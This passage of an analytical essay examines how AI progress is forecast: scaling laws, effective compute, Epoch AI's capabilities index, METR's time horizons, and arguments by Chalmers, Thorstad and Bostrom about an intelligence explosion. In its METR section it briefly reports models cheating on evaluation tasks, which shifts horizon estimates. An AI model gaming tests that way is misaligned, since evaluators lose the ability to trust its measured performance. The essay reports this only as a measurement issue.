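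The path matters even more at such low losses. Reaching the same target with Kaplan's split would take over 10⁵² FLOP. Any path would require at least 6.7 × 10¹⁸ tokens, nearly five million times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, because with fewer the data term alone would exceed 0.0022.

Epoch AI calls its compute estimate an upper bound because AI might transform science before it can imitate scientists perfectly, and might transform society by some means other than automating science. Neither reason rules out that a developer who scales up less efficiently could use more compute than the estimate and still fall short. The estimate is an upper bound only for a developer who can stay on the compute-optimal frontier up to that scale, and only if the scaling law still holds there.

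To turn compute into dates, Epoch AI projected spending, hardware prices and progress in algorithms. For algorithms, it started from the rate of progress in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year. It also reduced the probability of compute levels that earlier training runs had reached without producing transformative AI. It estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the published Chinchilla fit, and a summary posted with Convergence Analysis's explanation says that correcting them shortens the timelines.

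Developers have since moved towards reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not they look human. A model trained this way could become better at science while becoming easier to tell apart from a human scientist. The Direct Approach would then miss part of the improvement, much as the brain comparison misses improvements that make models smaller.

### Better methods as extra compute

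Most forecasters account for better architectures and training methods by using effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by an estimate of how many times more efficient the methods have become. A developer that uses four times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

This calculation assumes a form of path independence, in which tenfold better methods should lead to the same capabilities as ten times as many chips. In the notation of the first section, the summary number is c(x) = A × T. For the loss, this equivalence holds only if better methods leave the slope of the scaling curve unchanged, as Liu and Gore predict for variants of the transformer. Otherwise, the factor by which methods have improved depends on where on the curve someone measures it.

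*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides the most widely used estimates. Ho and colleagues fitted models of progress to data on hundreds of historical language models and estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their main model left out changes in slope, which contributed little when they were included. A version in which all progress came from changes in slope predicted held-out data no better than one with no progress.

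Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold improvement by experiment. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an older architecture, gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold. With published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total was still less than 100-fold.

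They then trained models of increasing size, with up to 29 million parameters. An early transformer and a modern one improved with compute at almost the same rate. The LSTM, the architecture that dominated language modelling before transformers and reads text one token at a time, improved more slowly. The removable loss followed

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

The table shows how much compute each curve requires for three values of the removable loss.

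| Removable loss | LSTM (FLOP) | Transformer (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7-fold |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 210-fold |

(For the first two losses, Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9-fold and 29-fold. The small differences probably come from rounding in the published constants. The last row is an extrapolation.)

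Suppose a forecaster measures the sevenfold advantage in small models and uses it to predict the removable loss of a transformer trained with 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The forecast would be 1.32, the loss of an LSTM trained with seven times that compute, but the transformer's own curve gives 0.91. A different multiplier would not fix this, because any single value is right at only one scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and account for a 3,360-fold improvement at that scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and adopting Hoffmann's rule contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and both contribute more at larger budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement might be only 20-fold, less than the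 32-fold that Moore's law would give over a decade.

### The choice of reference

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline a forecaster chooses. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute every year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The 63% growth requires no new inventions during the period, because the models' advantage over LSTMs widens as the compute budget grows.

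Much of what looks like steady invention could therefore result from higher spending. If budgets stopped growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too. Developers with small budgets would also have gained much less from research than the industry average, and might miss a method that only helps large models.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because the estimate extends curves from models with tens of millions of parameters across several orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% up or down, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. The effect still seems too large for forecasters to ignore. Changes between transformers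 look much more like a constant multiplier, which suggests that effective compute works reasonably well within one architecture but badly across architectures.

The assumption affects not only forecast dates but also forecasts of whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines this question. Released models gain about 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index for every tenfold increase in compute, and the paper assumes that tenfold better algorithms would add the same. It calculates that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%, and estimates that the current effect is smaller. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms would not be equivalent to more compute if progress depended on scale. In that case, we could no longer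 calculate the threshold from the returns to compute.

### A surface over many inputs

Caballero and colleagues respond to problems like these by keeping the inputs separate. Their Unified Neural Scaling Laws describe performance as a surface over all the inputs that vary, with a direction for each. In its simplest form, with two inputs x₁ and x₂, the surface is

y = a₀ + b × x₁^(−c₁) × x₂^(−c₂) + b₁ × x₁^(−k₁) + b₂ × x₂^(−k₂),

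where y is the error and the other letters are constants to fit. Without the term that contains both inputs, this is Hoffmann's formula, whose two separate terms act as bottlenecks. The added term shrinks as either input grows, so its size depends on both.

In the full form, each term can also bend, so that performance improves at one rate up to some combination of inputs and at another rate beyond it. The form can also give settings such as the learning rate a best value, by combining a term that falls as the setting increases with one that rises. The learning rate that spoiled Metz's extrapolation could therefore be one of the inputs.

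Caballero and colleagues tested their formula against several others by fitting each to part of a dataset and predicting held-out points at larger scales. Theirs was the most accurate on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Neither Hoffmann's formula nor an extension of it for repeated data was the most accurate on any of these tasks. On the loss data from Hoffmann's study, the typical error fell from about 1.7% with Hoffmann's formula to 0.4% with theirs. On language models trained with varying size, number of tokens and amount of distinct text, it fell from about 6% with the extended formula to 0.8% with theirs.

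The other three rivals were simplified versions of the new form, and their errors were often nearly as low. On Hoffmann's data, one had an error of 0.44%, against 0.38% for the full form. All four forms can in theory approximate any smooth surface, so the full form's remaining advantage comes from building in the right structure, such as bottlenecks and best values for settings. The tests did not include Videau's formula, in which parameters and data also reinforce each other. It is therefore unclear how much of the full form's added complexity a forecaster needs.

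A surface with more inputs also needs more varied experiments. Caballero and colleagues argue that adding relevant inputs can only reduce uncertainty about performance, which is true if the relationship is known. When researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs, every input adds constants to fit. Even with two inputs, if they always grow together, the fit becomes less stable as their exponents get closer. Kricheli and colleagues' measure of this instability grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so a gap ten times smaller makes the measure 100 times larger.

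Bends also make forecasting difficult. In one test, Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on a puzzle where they make no visible progress for the first few hundred steps and then improve. The form predicted the improvement, but a noiseless simulation showed that such a prediction works only if the fitted points lie close enough to a bend. A forecaster would still fail to anticipate a change in slope far beyond all existing models.

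Given a good surface, a forecaster can calculate the best path as they would for parameters and data alone, with settings that use no extra compute fixed at their best values. But each surface describes a single measure of performance. The best path for common-sense questions may differ from the best path for translation, and someone still has to decide which matters more. A company that also pays for inference may choose a different path on the same surface. To predict what developers will build, a forecaster needs to know these choices as well as the surface.

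The surface also covers only the inputs that researchers thought to vary. Even a very accurate surface fitted in 2022 to parameters, tokens and learning rates would not have covered the reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning that developers began to scale up two years later.

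## Forecasts that extrapolate test scores over time

Forecasters can also leave out the inputs. They plot the best score that any released model had achieved by each date, then fit a curve and extend it. They don't need to estimate f or choose a path x(s), because the date stands in for every input that developers increased and every method they improved, including the ones they kept secret.

A forecast that extrapolates test scores over time assumes that developers will keep finding ways to continue the trend. It doesn't need to specify which ways. Similarly, a forecast that extrapolates the record time for crossing the Atlantic assumes that people will keep building faster craft, but not whether a sailing ship, a steamer or an aircraft will set the next record. The test-score forecast can therefore hold even if developers change their way of scaling up models so much that a scaling law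 breaks. However, the curve doesn't show why scores rise, so nobody can tell from it when they will stop rising.

### One factor behind many tests

Scores on any one test are hard to extrapolate for long, because they stay near zero while the test is too hard and level off once it is too easy. Forecasters therefore combine scores from many tests. One method, principal component analysis, takes a table of models and their scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first component, and later components capture the remaining variation.

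In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models. They concluded that a few components are enough to predict many scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those components. In the notation of the first section, f(x) = h(z), where z is a short list of components instead of a single number. Two families may need different amounts of compute to reach the same z, but should then have the same abilities. Using this relationship, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. They also found that several abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves, though they had seemed to emerge suddenly, and that researchers can predict these curves from small models.

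Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the first component alone accounts for about 80% of the variance in scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the unexplained part still has a standard deviation of about 9 points (20 × √0.2). The 80% figure also depends on which models are in the table. Very weak and very strong models differ mainly in overall ability, so including both raises the share, and the first component would explain less among models of similar strength.

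The component also describes only the models that developers chose to build. If most developers add parameters, text, code and mathematics together, scores on many tests will rise together whether or not the abilities depend on each other. Mayilvahanan's team found that changing the training text affects some tests much more than others, so a forecaster who relies on the old component could misjudge a model with an unusual mix of training data.

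### How Epoch AI puts all models on one scale

A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, because a test that suits one is too hard or too easy for the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by linking tests through the models that took several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the product of a collaboration between Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty d and slope a for each test, all at once. The predicted score is

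score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 130 scores 12% on the easy test and almost nothing on the hard one. A model at 170 scores nearly 100% and 88%. Neither test alone gives much information about the distance between these two models, but a model at 150 scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its scores help place both tests on the same scale.

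Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points by convention, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives them as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model, from a pool of over three dozen tests covering coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Globaia notes that Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so old scores can shift by a few points.

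A single overall score hides differences that matter to users. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A forecaster interested in automated programming would therefore rank Fable 5.1 higher.

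The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of progress require a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius does for heat. It argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The index has equal steps only in the sense that, under the formula above, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a fixed amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated abilities rise in a straight line over time. Its method uses no dates or compute figures, so the straight line is a real pattern in the scores, but a steady rise in the index could still correspond to accelerating or slowing gains in useful work.

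### The index since 2024

Epoch AI has analysed the trend several times. With data extended back to December 2021, it found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, an acceleration it puts at 90%. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the slower rate is less certain than the faster one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and testing it on later data. For the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, but their forecasts would differ greatly, since the most extreme curve reaches infinity at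 a finite date.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6. The table compares some record-setting reasoning models with the fitted line.

| Model | Release | Index | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
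| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

All 13 record-setting models are within about 2.2 points of the line, a distance equal to eight weeks of progress. During this period developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and improved their harnesses, yet the trend shows no obvious bend.

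Astra came out two days after Epoch AI downloaded its data, so it provides a small test of the line's forecast. The line gave 165.3 for that date, and Lee reports a score of 166 for Astra. The scale had shifted slightly in between, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161 to 162. Extended to the end of 2026, the line gives 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed experts on software and reasoning tasks and found that the time people need strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project,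 a forecasting group, as calling this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The time horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, or a 3.4-fold increase a year. In METR's January 2026 update, the doubling time since 2024 was about 89 days, or a 17-fold increase a year. After two years, a two-hour horizon would grow to 23 hours at the slower rate and nearly 600 hours at the faster one. A later report by Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase a year.

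Estimates of the newest models' horizons have become very sensitive to how METR scores them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when such attempts count as failures than when they count as successes. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

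METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so a horizon of 71 hours depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve beyond those tasks. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. According to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

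ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times affect the results. METR had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had only a rough estimate. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

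Even an accurate doubling time may not measure a steady improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons are passing through the 2-to-30-minute range will show rapid doublings with only a modest gain in ability.

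### Testing the forecasts on past data

Pimpale and colleagues checked whether forecasts based on dates do better than forecasts based on training compute. They used 38 models and six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Their one-step methods predict the score directly from the date or compute, using a fitted S-curve. Their two-step methods first use a fitted straight line to predict a general measure of ability from the date or compute, then use a fitted S-curve to predict the score from that measure.

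The two general measures were the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The team measured compute as the smallest amount of pre-training compute that would reach each model's loss under Hoffmann's formula. This adjustment places every model on the compute-optimal frontier, so that small models trained on a lot of text are not assigned more compute than their performance justifies.

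The team divided the models into four groups by date. It fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

| Route to the test score | Starting from compute | Starting from the date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
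| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date gave the most accurate forecasts, but only when the forecast went through a general measure of ability. When Pimpale's team predicted the scores of all the models, including weaker ones, the date was the worst predictor, with a typical error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute and 6.8 for the first component. Developers keep releasing small, cheap models, so the date alone is a poor predictor of a randomly chosen model's score. It becomes informative at the frontier, where developers compete to produce the best model and the premise of continued search is most plausible.

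These error estimates are rough because there were few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. The two-step methods also assume that the same S-curve relates general ability to test scores in old and new models. This again means assuming that it doesn't matter how a developer raised general ability.

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the date and Elo rating to forecast scores on three tests of agents for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, they predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best public harnesses. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the corresponding predictions were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research where a score of 1 matches a human expert, they predicted 0.73. They expected scores to reach 1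 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Pimpale's forecast for SWE-bench can be partly checked. In Pimpale's method, the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line over time. The team forecast 87% for January 2026 in one place and 85% in another, and 90% for around March. Extending the line back from these figures gives roughly 70% to 80% for August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* put the actual best score that month at about 75%, and noted that AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, required 85% by the end of the month. Pimpale's extrapolation therefore did well over half a year and the faster scenario was too optimistic, although this is one date on one test, with an informal source for the outcome.

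The team expected SWE-bench scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with good harnesses, and in January 2028 with its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% with the best public harness and about 33% with the team's. A forecaster who extends the record without specifying the harness therefore assumes that other people will keep improving harnesses.

### Two readings of the faster trend

The best test scores have risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024, even though developers changed what they were scaling several times. This could mean that the choice of what to scale hardly affects the rate of progress. An underlying constraint, such as total investment or the number of good researchers, may set that rate instead, in which case a forecaster can ignore which inputs those resources go into.

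Alternatively, the faster rate may come from a few new methods that developers expanded quickly from a low base. Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were cheap only while it was a small part of the budget. If so, progress will slow when the new methods become a large part of the budget, unless developers find another input that is cheap to increase.

The smoothness of the frontier is weaker evidence for path independence than it looks, because the frontier contains only the best models from all developers. If one company chooses a poor path, its models drop out of the frontier and the trend continues unchanged. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly through pre-training, a score of 137.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three days earlier and could reason before answering, scored 141.8, a lead of nearly four months at the later rate of progress. The choice of path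 mattered to the two companies, even if it didn't affect the trend.

However, reinforcement learning is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, because non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster. Their best score rose by little more than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by ten points in less than eleven months, with GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that came at about the same time, including more test-time compute and more reinforcement learning.

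The kinds of tasks that improved fit the second reading better. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those scores best, although the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

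METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, went beyond easily checked tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some other capabilities continued to improve exponentially. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

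These results show that models are weak at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real research tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. He used little if any data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. His evidence also covers only a few months, but this kind of evidence is needed to tell whether progress on tests carries over to real work.

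### Signs of a further acceleration

Data from inside Anthropic complicate both readings. METR examined the company's research for 11 weeks and published a report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

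METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If this is right, existing models now play an important part in developing the next ones, and a curve fitted to earlier years barely reflects their contribution. METR considers this estimate very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the published report.

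Estimates of the rate of progress depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. A forecaster who charts only public releases can therefore miss a change of pace for months.

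Epoch AI's public scores show how much the measured rate of improvement depends on the endpoints. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose about 22 points a year if measured to Fable 5 in June 2026, but about 18 if measured to Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic also went from 3 points behind the frontier to the lead during this time. A company that catches up has to improve faster than the frontier, so its acceleration can overstate the field's.

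A slowdown to the old rate would show fairly quickly. If the frontier began to rise by 6 points a year instead of 14, it would be 4 points below the extended line after six months, near the lower edge of Epoch AI's current 90% interval, and 8 points below after a year. If new methods explain the faster rise, this slowdown should come when reinforcement learning and test-time compute can no longer grow much faster than total spending. If the 14-point rate held for a year or two after that point, with no other input growing rapidly from a low base, there would be much stronger support for the view that the path hardly matters. Forecasters would need to know how developers divide their compute to recognise that situation, and extrapolating scores was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

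## Arguments that assume a single line of increasing capability

Philosophers and AI safety researchers also make predictions about very capable systems without extrapolating a measured curve. They start from the idea that some minds are more intelligent than others and reason about minds much further up that scale. They use this reasoning to argue that AI will improve itself explosively, that an enlarged human or chimpanzee brain would have particular abilities, and that scaled-up versions of present models will be safe or dangerous.

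### Machines that design better machines

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design a machine better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
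- If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
- If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He also sets aside cases in which a disaster or a decision to stop prevents systems from using their abilities.

The step beyond human level in Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve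 the algorithm or train for longer. If the first human-level AI came from a method that is not extendible, Chalmers expects the AI to help researchers find one that is.

The step to far superhuman AI rests on his proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase, his example of what superintelligence might require, takes 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, infinitely many generations produce a total increase of only about 21%. If the gain declines more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes more than 10¹⁹ generations.

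A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by saying that if people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and education would explode. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), suggests that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns in teaching, and that a defender of Good's argument could say that AI design is different. The two arguments have the same form, so whether each succeeds depends on whether proportionality holds for teaching or for AI design, respectively.

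In the same reply, Chalmers responds to the computer scientist Drew McDermott's objection that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers says he needs an extendible method only for the step just beyond human level, where a small extension is enough. He doesn't expect one method to keep working throughout, because more intelligent systems would come up with better ones. Designers can improve a system by small steps, which he calls hill-climbing, or go straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one.

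The argument therefore doesn't require a scaling path that is canonical because it is optimal. It would still work if designers first scaled up pre-training, then reinforcement learning, then something nobody has thought of yet. Like the forecasts that extrapolate test scores over time, it assumes that someone keeps finding the next method. Evidence that increasing one input no longer improves capability doesn't refute it, and a smooth scaling law for one input gives it little support.

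### The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Chalmers describes some critics as holding that there are many ways to evaluate a mind, "no one of which deserves the canonical status of 'intelligence'". For these critics, he gives a version of his argument that uses two specific abilities. G is an ability that helps to create systems with more of it, as programming ability might, and H is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

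Let G′(a) be the highest level of G that system a could give to a system it creates. Suppose humans can create a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1, and suppose that a system with more G always has at least proportionately more G′. Each generation can then multiply G by at least δ again, so after n generations it is at least δⁿ times the human level. For H to rise too, every level y of H must have some level x of G such that

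if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.

Chalmers requires this to hold for only one type of system, and if that type is narrow, a single path would satisfy the requirement. If it held for every possible system, it would be a weak form of path independence, because enough G would guarantee a high H however a designer had reached that level of G.

Without path independence, the argument still supports a weaker conclusion. If its assumptions hold, at least one path leads to explosive growth in both abilities, but today's developers may not be on that path. Programming ability could rise a lot while other abilities lag behind, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. He finds the link to G more plausible for doing science than for being happy, though he adds that systems with high G might be good at creating happy systems without being happy themselves.

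Current models give some reason to take this obstacle seriously. They have improved rapidly at programming and mathematics, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so a weakness in it could also limit G.

### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may have general intelligence but disputes the assumption of sustained growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put far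 more people and money into research.

Drug researchers and chip makers went through many new methods, and their research productivity fell anyway. This counts against a reply that defenders of an intelligence explosion could make, that each new method opens a fresh supply of easy discoveries. But the chip industry also shows that exponential improvement can continue for decades despite falling productivity if enough effort is added. AI systems could supply that effort themselves, though an explosion requires their effort to grow faster than discoveries become harder, for long enough to matter. Thorstad adds that a single process that is hard to speed up, such as building factories, could hold back everything else.

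There is little direct evidence for proportionality. Chalmers points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The example is also about design ability rather than intelligence, since many people as intelligent as Turing designed no computers. METR's estimate that AI use explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is more relevant, but it also covers a short period and can't show that the effect would last through 49 generations.

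Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the idea of an intelligence explosion widely known, treats growth more formally. Thorstad sets out its formula:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that the system does all the design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. How fast its intelligence grows then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

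| Recalcitrance as I grows | Rate of change of I | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | proportional to I² | Infinite in a finite time |
| Stays constant | proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | constant | A straight line |
| Rises as I² | proportional to 1/I | As the square root of time |

Bostrom considers the case in the top row. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post on Thorstad's paper, he supports it by arguing that past progress in hardware and software suggests intelligence has been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

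The formula can predict something from the level of intelligence alone only if recalcitrance has one value at each level. This is a form of path independence, and recent evidence contradicts it. When developers turned from pre-training to reinforcement learning in 2024, the effort needed for the next improvement depended on which input they increased and how much of it they were already using. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to vary with the path, since he thinks it might fall sharply once researchers had copied a first human brain in software. A growth model built on his formula therefore has to specify a path, while Chalmers's argument that an explosion is possible doesn't.

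### The units of intelligence

Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than the inputs. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

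Whether growth counts as linear, however, depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player 400 points ahead of an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player 800 points ahead has odds of about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible metric that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, grows exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings.

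*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives a more extreme example. In a world that consisted only of chess, perfect play would be the highest possible intelligence, so let I = 1 stand for it. A program whose intelligence rises steadily from 0 to 1 shows no intelligence explosion. If the same program's intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play.

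Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units, so settling this part of the dispute requires a canonical scale as well as a canonical path. Measuring research results directly avoids much of this problem, and Thorstad's evidence on drugs is already of this kind.

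### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

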